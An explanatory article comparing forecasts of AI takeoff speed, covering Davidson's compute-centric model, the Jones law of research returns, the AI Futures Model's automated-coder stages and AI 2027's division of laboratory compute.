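# Does AI takeoff speed depend on training compute or on the work of deployed AI systems?

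## What is the disagreement about?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it, and then advances further. Takeoff speed is how fast this happens. Forecasters who agree that a takeoff is possible disagree about what would drive it. Some expect progress to accelerate because developers train ever larger models. Others think it would accelerate because AI systems do research inside AI companies, or because AI's work in the rest of the economy earns money to buy more computing power.

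### Four uses for the same chips

A company that builds frontier AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can use the specialised chips it owns or rents in four ways. It can train a new model, which means adjusting a huge set of numbers until the model performs well. The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes is the model's training compute. It can run experiments, including training runs that don't produce a released model, and these use experimental compute. It can run copies of an existing model inside the laboratory to write code and test ideas for the next model, or it can run copies for customers. Both of these use inference compute, which some older papers call runtime compute.

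AI labour is the useful work that these running copies do, either inside the laboratory (internal deployment) or for customers (external deployment). Forecasters compare it with human work by counting human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much as one person in a working day, on tasks the AI can do.

A chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory in which customers, capability research and safety research compete for the same compute. Laboratories can divide their compute unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You (2025) that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for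 experiments.

Anyone who forecasts takeoff therefore has to decide, explicitly or implicitly, which use of the chips speeds up AI progress. Someone who thinks capability comes from scale will naturally choose training. Someone who thinks research talent is the scarce input will look at the AI copies working inside the laboratory, and someone who thinks money is scarce will look at the copies serving customers. No camp treats experiments as the main driver, but they matter because they may be what AI researchers run short of.

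### Speed, dates and impact

Takeoff speed is how long takeoff lasts. Forecasters discuss when it happens separately, as "timelines". Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, and counts it as readily automatable if automating it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give cases in which this transition takes from half a year to sixteen years.

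Other forecasters choose different endpoints. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports that the group expects this to take a year and a half at full speed. That figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson's because they cover different ranges of AI capability.

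The *Takeoff speeds report* associates faster takeoff with a longer wait for AGI (in Davidson's usage, AI that can do every cognitive task), if the effort needed to build AGI is held constant. If much weaker systems can already do a fifth of the work, they help to build the rest, so takeoff is long but AGI arrives sooner. Takeoff is short when weaker systems are of little use until near the end, and AGI then arrives later because developers had little help from AI along the way.

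"Takeoff" can also refer either to growth in what AI could do (capabilities takeoff) or to growth in what people actually use it for and how much the world changes as a result (impact takeoff). Davidson describes how either could be faster than the other. Regulators might keep very capable AI out of most of the economy and relax the rules over decades, so that a fast capabilities takeoff led to a slow impact takeoff. Or the delay between invention and adoption might shrink as systems improve, so that impact rose faster than capability. Impact also depends on physical equipment. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour working with a fixed stock of machinery and technology raises GDP only about fourfold.

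Neither kind of takeoff is easy to measure. GDP reflects AI's impact only after a delay. To measure capability, researchers use proxies such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

Davidson distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that could fully automate it. If a model could do half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough inference compute to run one copy, it could replace hardly anyone. A takeoff forecast therefore needs an assumption about how much labour the available inference compute will provide, and these assumptions differ a great deal.

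### Where the dispute began

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued for a continuous acceleration. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so someone will build it earlier, and it will already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

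Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, whereas the table of historical growth in the *Takeoff speeds report* lists a doubling time of 19 years for 2019. A continuous takeoff, meaning one without sudden jumps, can also be very fast.

### Three accounts of the acceleration

Forecasters who start from training scale hold that a model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2 but could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.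 These forecasters describe takeoff in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do a modest share of them. The speed is how quickly developers raise the effective compute of their largest training runs, and it increases with rising spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. AI labour affects takeoff through each of these three factors. Davidson's 2023 model has this form.

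The account based on AI research starts from a feedback loop in which better AI leads to further improvements in AI. Eth and Davidson consider systems that can do every task in AI research and development, from choosing the question to training the next system. Such systems could find better algorithms, which would make them more capable or cheaper to run, and the improved systems would do more research. A software intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating progress from better algorithms alone, with no new chips. One obstacle is that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson also examine two others, which are that a fixed stock of chips limits experiments and that training each new generation can take months.

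On the economic account, takeoff speed depends on how much useful work AI does outside the laboratory and how much of the proceeds people reinvest. Better AI raises output, the output finances more chips for training, experiments and inference, and those chips make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" can mean the GDP of a country or the revenue of a single AI company, and that AI companies already use their growing revenue to buy chips and data. Wider use of AI also generates training data. Davidson's slides add that AI speeds up hardware research in the chip industry, which makes compute cheaper.

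The accounts overlap because a trained model supplies the labour, the labour improves the next model, and customers pay for both. Davidson's takeoff model includes all three links. Two forecasters can agree on these links and still differ by years in their forecasts because they disagree about how strong each link is.

### A law for research

To discuss the strength of an arrow one needs some mathematics, though only one equation. The economist Charles Jones published the model of innovation behind it in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that $A$ doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. For a sense of scale, Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 on its basic task of predicting text at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling of $A$ roughly every nine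 months. The law is

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ improves and $R$ is research effort, a single quantity that lumps together human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ is an elasticity: the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. With $\lambda = 1$, doubling the research effort doubles the pace of improvement. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the pace rises by only 41 per cent, perhaps because the newcomers repeat each other's work.

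The exponent $\beta$ captures diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate,

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

and if $\beta$ is positive, a research team of constant size makes slower and slower proportional progress as $A$ rises. Researchers take the easy improvements first. A team that has halved the cost of training by removing obvious waste has to look harder for the next halving. Economists find the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

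How much more effort? The growth rate stays level when $R^{\lambda}$ rises exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which happens when each doubling of research effort goes with $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of $A$. This ratio is the return to research, $r$: the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (Under steady exponential growth, current effort and cumulative effort double equally fast, so either will do.)

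Now let AI do the research. Suppose that better algorithms let the same chips do proportionally more research, so that $R = kA$ for some constant $k$. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of $\lambda - \beta$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so that $r$ is above 1, growth speeds up as $A$ rises. This is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even when human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down, and if $r$ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Each doubling of $A$ doubles research effort, and $r$ is above 1 if that doubling of effort more than doubles $A$ in turn.

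Here is a worked case of each, with $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling of $A$ that takes twelve months.

| Doubling of $A$ | $r = 2$ ($\beta = 0.5$) | $r = 0.5$ ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| All four | about 31 months | 15 years |

In the left-hand case, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of $A$, so each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for results like this, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No physical process will do that, so some limit that the equation leaves out must end the acceleration earlier. In the right-hand case, $A$ gains the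 same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time.

The value of $r$ determines only whether progress accelerates by itself, not how fast takeoff is. In the right-hand case, if automation multiplied research effort by ten on the first day, every entry in the column would shrink tenfold. Four doublings would then take 18 months instead of 15 years, even though progress would still slow down the whole way. Eth and Davidson expect an even larger jump. They argue that shortly after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a different threshold, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Rapid progress can occur below that threshold,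 and a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible.

The weakest step in the derivation is probably $R = kA$. It assumes that savings in training bring equal savings in running a model, and that research grows in proportion to AI labour. The second assumption fails if AI researchers and experiments are complements, meaning that a shortage of one makes more of the other nearly useless. If they are substitutes, extra AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments.

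Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption by multiplying $r$ by two other elasticities: how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to $A$. Acceleration sustains itself when the product of all three exceeds 1. The simple rule about $r$ is the special case in which the two extra elasticities multiply to 1. If they multiply to 0.5, $r$ has to exceed 2. That is demanding, because Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1, and Eth and Davidson argue only that it is probably above 1.

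## How does a forecast built on training compute work?

The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a certain AI, then works out when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors* (2020, short for "biological anchors") set the pattern that Davidson later followed. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP would have been enough to train transformative AI (AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold) with the algorithms of 2020. Her median was about $10^{35}$. She then projected that spending on the largest training run would double every two and a half years until it reached 1 per cent of American GDP, that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would also double every two and a half years, and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to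 three years. Multiplying spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency gives the effective compute of the largest run, and transformative AI is forecast to arrive when this passes the requirement.

In *Bio Anchors*, these trends continue at fixed rates, regardless of what AI can do in the meantime. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) lets them change as AI improves. Investors spend more once AI looks valuable, and systems that fall short of AGI help with the research. He also forecasts when a weaker AI will arrive, which marks the start of takeoff.

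Davidson's median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take $10^{36}$ FLOP. The largest training run at the time had used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so a developer using 2020 algorithms would have needed about 300 billion times as much compute. The framework assumes that these algorithms would produce AGI with enough compute, and that each algorithmic advance reduces the amount needed. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms.

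### A gap of ten thousand

Davidson estimates that AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks would take $10^{32}$ FLOP to train, again with 2020 algorithms, and that AGI would take 10,000 times as much. He calls this factor the effective FLOP gap. He acknowledges that its size is a guess, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Some of the evidence on the size of the gap comes from language models. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size would take AI from being able to do a fifth of tasks to all of them, a gap of about 100,000 times. Extrapolated benchmark scores suggest that language models will master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. The tasks people do for a living vary more than benchmarks do, so the gap for those tasks may be larger.

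Evidence from brain size suggests a much smaller gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses studies of brain volume and IQ to estimate that a 10 per cent larger brain is worth about 4.5 IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger, which Davidson calls heroic, gives a gain of about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times more data, so the gap in training compute is a factor of 100.

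AI might learn the easier tasks from attempts that last seconds, while each attempt at the harder tasks takes a month of work. That difference alone could mean the harder tasks require 100,000 times as much training compute. But firms find it awkward to automate only part of a job, so a system may have to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before anyone can profitably give it a fifth of the work. In that case, the gap in training compute would be small. Davidson settles on a gap of 10,000 times and considers anything from ten to 100 million times plausible.

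### Crossing the gap without help from AI

Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its parts add up:

$$g(\text{effective compute}) = g(\text{spending}) + g(\text{FLOP per dollar}) + g(\text{algorithmic efficiency})$$

Davidson supposes that the world "wakes up" when AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that investment then grows faster. This was still speculation when he released his report in January 2023, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* recalls. For chips and algorithms he fits the law of research described above to past data. Each doubling of cumulative research spending on chips brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For algorithms the return is about 1.25, from much shakier data. These are his estimates for the years after wake-up, with people doing all the research:

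| What grows | Rate per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% | Output doubles about every three years |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | 72%, up to a cap | Developers concentrate existing chips on one run |
| FLOP per dollar | about 23% at first, then faster | Annual research spending grows by 17%, but the cumulative total responds slowly |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% | Research spending grows by 25% |

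Effective compute rises about fivefold a year at first, then about two-and-a-half-fold once the share of chips reaches its cap. The average over the whole gap is a little over threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Davidson describes this as the takeoff that would occur if companies used their AI systems only for demonstrations. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives twelve years.

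### Where AI labour enters

At each step, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. AI then does those tasks in chip research, algorithm research and the wider economy. As a result, chips and algorithms improve faster, and higher GDP pays for larger training runs. The model then repeats the calculation with the new totals. Including this work by AI systems shortens the forecast from twelve years to five.

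The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified version of the research part:

$$I = L^{1-f} C^{f}$$

Here $I$ is the total input to algorithm research, $L$ the number of human researchers, $C$ the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and $f$ the fraction of research tasks that AI does. The growth rate of $I$ is $(1-f)$ times the growth rate of $L$ plus $f$ times the growth rate of $C$. If effective compute grows at 100 per cent a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth rate of research input, about as much as Davidson expects from hiring people. He thinks AI would actually have to do around 35 per cent of the tasks to add as much as hiring does, because the simplified equation leaves out some bottlenecks.

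The full model includes those bottlenecks. If AI does half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running huge numbers of AI copies on the automated half could raise output by up to another factor of four, at which point the tasks left to people limit output. The total gain is between 1.25-fold and twofold when AI does 20 per cent of tasks, and between fourfold and about sixtyfold when it does 75 per cent. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in takeoff. Davidson also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the average job, so by the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already do two fifths of those in research.

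In this loop, better algorithms raise the effective compute of the next training run, so AI can do more kinds of tasks. They also let the same chips run more copies of the AI on tasks it can already do.

To measure how much AI labour adds to takeoff speed, Davidson reruns several scenarios with automation switched off. Takeoff lengthens from 5 years to 14 in the central scenario (the summary gives 12) and from 16 years to 64 in a slow one. With aggressive assumptions, it lengthens only from 0.4 years to 0.9. So training compute can produce a very fast takeoff without any AI labour, provided that the gap is small and developers can quickly put a much larger share of the world's chips into one run. In the central scenario, though, AI labour accounts for more than half of the average speed, so the forecast usually cited for the training-compute account also relies on AI labour.

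### Spare inference compute

In the model, AI can take over a task only if there is also enough inference compute to replace the people who do it. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that about 10 per cent of the world's compute runs AI for algorithm research after wake-up. It also assumes that each AGI produces about sixty times as much research as a person, because it thinks faster, doesn't sleep and is better motivated.

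With these assumptions, inference compute is almost never the bottleneck, because the training requirement is so large. A world with enough chips for a training run of $10^{36}$ FLOP could, on Davidson's figures, run about 10 trillion AGIs. He notes that if training AGI took less than $10^{28}$ FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. His conclusion that inference compute is plentiful therefore depends on his guess about the training requirement.

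In the framework, plentiful inference compute can also make up for a smaller training run. A developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it work for longer, for instance by generating many answers and keeping the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to mathematics problems and picking the best helped as much as using a model thirty times larger. A training run ten times too small for AGI might therefore be enough if the resulting model got a hundred times the thinking time.

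In a larger example, Davidson imagines a developer doing a training run of $10^{34}$ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI would require. The developer then uses as much inference compute as 100 billion AGIs would need. If the weaker model wastes 99 per cent of that compute by thinking longer, the developer still gets the output of a billion AGIs, far more labour than AI research employs today. Davidson thinks using more inference compute to make up for less training could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of ten to a thousand, and possibly more. Including this effect brings his best-guess date for AGI forward by about five years.

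It is uncertain how far developers can trade inference compute for training compute. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on a draft, the reviewer complained that Davidson had left this trade switched off although the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson read the experiments as showing that developers could make the trade over a few factors of ten and would then need new tricks, while a theoretical argument seemed to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict, because he or she had built a version of the theory in which the trade stops at a factor of about a thousand. The published summary lists the cap on this trade among the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed.

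### Three years, on certain conditions

To allow for this uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median takeoff is about three years, compared with five when every input is set to his best guess. Takeoff is faster partly because a low requirement for AGI rules out a wide gap, which lowers the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. It is also faster partly because in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than other work. All the figures below assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

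| Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, median requirement $10^{36}$ FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation, median requirement $10^{31}$ FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's own estimates cover a wider range than the simulation's because he accounts for factors the model omits. A sudden jump in ability would shorten takeoff, while delays in gathering data and deploying systems would lengthen it. Assuming continuous progress, he gives about a 15 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than one year and about a 40 per cent chance that it lasts more than five. He finds it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from the model unless training AGI with 2020 algorithms would have taken at least $10^{38}$ FLOP.

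With the same range of training requirements as *Bio Anchors*, the median date for AGI moves from 2053 to 2043. Most of the change comes from the help that AI systems provide before AGI.

Because of that help, a slower takeoff also brings AGI earlier if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed. If AGI still takes $10^{36}$ FLOP and the gap widens from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, the weaker AI needs only $10^{32}$ FLOP instead of $10^{34}$, so it can start helping sooner. When Davidson tested this in the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

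The relation reverses if AGI is easier to build. A median requirement of $10^{31}$ brings the median date for AGI forward to 2034 and also makes takeoff faster. Takeoff is faster because the gap can't be wider than the distance from today's AI to AGI, and because developers who start takeoff early can still move many of the world's chips into their largest run.

### Objections and replies

In this model, a single number, effective compute, determines what share of human work AI can do. Real abilities don't line up on one scale. Calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads, but they can do little besides arithmetic. Davidson accepts this point, which is his main reason for taking long takeoffs seriously. Memory, speed and tirelessness might let AI do a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest. He also concedes that the evidence from brain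 size doesn't account for this possibility.

A related objection is that the set of tasks changes, so an AI that could do all the work of 2020 might not be able to do the work of 2035. The *Takeoff speeds report* answers that a new task can count as a new use for an older task that AI can't yet do, and that the model already makes such tasks more important over time. Davidson adds that a sceptic can treat the percentages as an arbitrary scale between today's AI and AGI. This keeps the arithmetic consistent, but it would be hard to tell when AI had passed the 20 per cent mark and takeoff had begun.

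Having to guess the gap is a more serious problem, because the gap affects takeoff speed more than any other input except the training requirement for AGI. The reviewer argued that the training needed to get from amateur to champion at Go is poor evidence for the difference between the easiest paid task for AI and the hardest. Other evidence, such as brain size, sets only a minimum for the gap, so in the reviewer's view a forecaster should take the largest minimum. Davidson had in effect averaged them, and the reviewer seems to be right about this. The reviewer's approach would widen the gap and slow takeoff. Davidson gives heavy weight to differences between kinds of task, but he gives equal weight to the awkwardness of partial automation, which narrows the gap.

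The reviewer also objected that effective compute is calculated by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at every scale. The reviewer cited a comparison of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. To match a transformer trained with $C$ times some reference amount of compute, an LSTM needed about $C^{1.18}$ times that amount. At that rate, the transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of about 150 between $10^{24}$ and $10^{36}$ FLOP. A few such advances would bring AGI much closer than the model predicts, but the published version still uses a plain multiplier.

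The reviewer also said it would not be surprising if some new trick "pushes us rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Davidson puts the probability of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6 per cent. He starts from a survey of 38 technological trends, about half of which contained such jumps. He lowers this rate sharply because the surveyors were looking for jumps and because AGI is such a broad achievement. He also lengthens takeoff by about 30 per cent to account for delays in developing and deploying AI that the model leaves out.

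No one had tested the model against events. The reviewer proposed starting it in 2012 to see whether it would have predicted the following decade, and compared the whole exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750.

### Training compute since 2023

Since the forecast was made, its main physical input, training compute, has grown quickly, but there are reasons to doubt that this will last. Epoch AI estimated from mid-2025 figures that OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. It judged that leading laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for only another year or two, by giving training a larger share of their total compute.

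Davidson's fastest takeoffs rely on moving chips that are idle or in other use into the largest training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the total stock of compute grows 2.2-fold, training's share more than doubles each year. A laboratory that started with a tenth of its compute in final training runs, about the share Josh You estimated for OpenAI's research compute in 2024, would have nothing left to move after about three years. The *Takeoff speeds report* infers that scaling up early makes a sudden takeoff less likely, because developers will already have moved these chips into training before AI becomes very capable.

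After that, training can grow only as fast as the stock of chips, and large clusters take a long time to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. On the old trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would appear around 2030, but these delays would push it to around 2035. Epoch says the effect could be half as large, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which shows that a determined company can beat the usual schedule.

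According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have also grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms. If the current trend continues, the leading runs will reach that limit around 2027.

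Whitfill and others examined a possible slowdown in training compute in a 2025 paper. Such a slowdown could lengthen takeoff, because chips and spending provide more than half of the growth in effective compute in Davidson's table, even after the share of chips has reached its cap. Algorithmic progress alone, at the 31 per cent a year that Davidson chose as a cautious rate, would take thirty years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every nine months, as Cunningham and colleagues found for matching GPT-2, it would take ten years without any help from AI. That rate may not hold for harder tasks, and a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments.

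New flagship models no longer always take more compute to train than the ones before them. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This doesn't contradict Davidson's model, since better algorithms can give a smaller run more effective compute, but it does mean that a FLOP count can no longer serve as a proxy for capability. The leading closed models of 2026 have no public estimates of training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs are still growing as fast as the forecast requires.

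## How does a forecast built on AI researchers work?

The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo released in December 2025, is the most detailed current forecast in which the work of AI researchers drives the acceleration. It models one leading laboratory, whereas Davidson's model covers the whole economy. Its developers also measure progress in effective compute, so larger training runs still contribute. But they estimate how much effective compute is needed by extrapolating AI's performance on programming tasks, not by comparison with the brain. In most of their simulations, the majority of the progress towards AGI comes from better software.

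### From writing code to choosing experiments

The forecast has three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming, but people still decide which ideas to try. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

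After that, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Along the way, it matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developers' last milestone is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

### The equations

The same equations apply in all three stages. The developers divide coding into many tasks of different difficulty. The labour $G_i$ that goes into task $i$ is

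$$G_i = H_i + \eta_i K_i$$

where $H_i$ is human labour, $K_i$ is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and $\eta_i$ is how much work a unit of that compute does. For any task, $\eta_i$ is zero until effective compute reaches the level at which AI can do it, and then it rises.

The tasks combine into total coding labour $L$, and more work on one task only slightly makes up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI did half the tasks in unlimited quantity and all the programmers moved to the other half. If the tasks count equally, $L$ would rise only 2.8-fold. Extra programmers working in parallel also get in each other's way, so the forecast uses roughly the square root of $L$, which would rise only 1.7-fold.

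Coding labour and experimental compute $C_x$ then combine into experiment throughput, the rate at which the laboratory gets experiments done:

$$X = \left[\,w\,(C_x^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-w)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \approx -0.155$$

The weight $w$ sets the relative importance of the two inputs. Because $\rho$ is slightly negative, the inputs are mild complements, and even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor. The developers' 90 per cent interval for that factor runs from 2 to about 200, so they are very unsure how much a shortage of chips would hold AI programmers back.

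Multiplying throughput by research taste $T$ gives research effort, which improves software efficiency $S$ according to the Jones law described earlier:

$$R = T X, \qquad \dot{S} = R\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad E = C_{\text{train}}\,S$$

The last equation closes the loop, because effective compute $E$ determines how good the next AI's coding and taste will be.

The developers measure taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher at 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher at 3.7. In their model, every tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI's taste by the same number of standard deviations. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the laboratory's average taste improves slowly until AI is better than nearly everyone. The evidence for this scale includes a survey with only twelve respondents. It is also unclear whether the scale holds far beyond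 the human range, where an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about fifty times as much value from each experiment. The developers cap taste, but the cap has little effect near the human range.

Can better taste sustain the acceleration by itself? Hold experiments and training compute fixed, and let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Then $T$ is proportional to $S^m$, and

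$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} \propto S^{m-\beta}$$

If $m$ exceeds $\beta$, growth speeds up even without more chips or better coding. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. Lifland's median values were $m = 0.248$ and $\beta = 0.315$. With these numbers, each doubling of research speed takes $2^{\beta/m-1}$, or about 1.2, times as long as the one before, so improvements in taste slow down unless something else speeds up research. In 38 per cent of his simulations, taste alone was enough to make growth speed up.

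### Training compute still matters

A growing supply of chips can help. Training compute raises $E$ directly, and experimental compute raises $X$. The developers supply a forecast in which growth in both kinds of compute slows over the coming decades.

This slowdown in compute growth can lengthen takeoff. One change of settings delays the Automated Coder until January 2040, and superintelligence follows about 4.2 years later. The gap is 2.7 years under a setting that brings the Automated Coder sooner. When the developers produced almost the same delay by changing a different assumption, takeoff again lasted about 4.2 years. They attribute most of the extra time to compute growing more slowly by the time the Automated Coder arrives. A forecast built on AI researchers can therefore still depend on how fast the stock of chips grows.

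In the first version of the forecast, a better algorithm improved the laboratory's AI at once, although in reality the laboratory must first train a model with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected this by simulating the leading model's training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

### What the AI researchers run on

The developers assume that the laboratory divides its compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and AI coders. They formally define the Automated Coder as an AI that, if placed in a present-day laboratory and given 5 per cent of the laboratory's compute, would get as much coding done as the whole human staff would without AI. An AI that could write any program but needed half the laboratory's chips wouldn't qualify.

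An older milestone, the superhuman coder, required far more. To reach it, AI had to match a laboratory with thirty times as many programmers, each as good as the laboratory's best and working thirty times as fast.

These equations assume that coding uses compute but that research taste, the judgement needed to choose good experiments, does not. As soon as an AI's taste is better than a researcher's, the laboratory can use it without giving up any chips. That seems too optimistic, since choosing good experiments may require long reasoning that uses a lot of compute. This assumption matters most in the later stages, when taste drives progress and extra coding adds little because compute limits experiments.

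The fixed percentages may instead make the forecast too slow, because a laboratory that could move chips to wherever they were most useful would progress at least as fast. The developers considered modelling this but found it hard to work out the best division. For example, a laboratory that wanted the best possible model by December would use all its chips for experiments and then, at some date, switch them all to training. One developer expected a check to show that the assumed split between experiments and AI coders was inefficient.

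### How *AI 2027* divided the chips

Some of the same people had already described such a laboratory. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagined an American company that automates its research during 2027. They chose that year because they considered it the most likely single year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. For a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how the company would use its chips:

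| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Experiments' share of compute grows the most because AI researchers produce more ideas than the company can test. Dean keeps the share for running those researchers at 6 per cent because additional researchers would have too little compute for experiments. In his forecast, that is enough to run hundreds of thousands of fast copies. Customers get a smaller share partly because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them internally.

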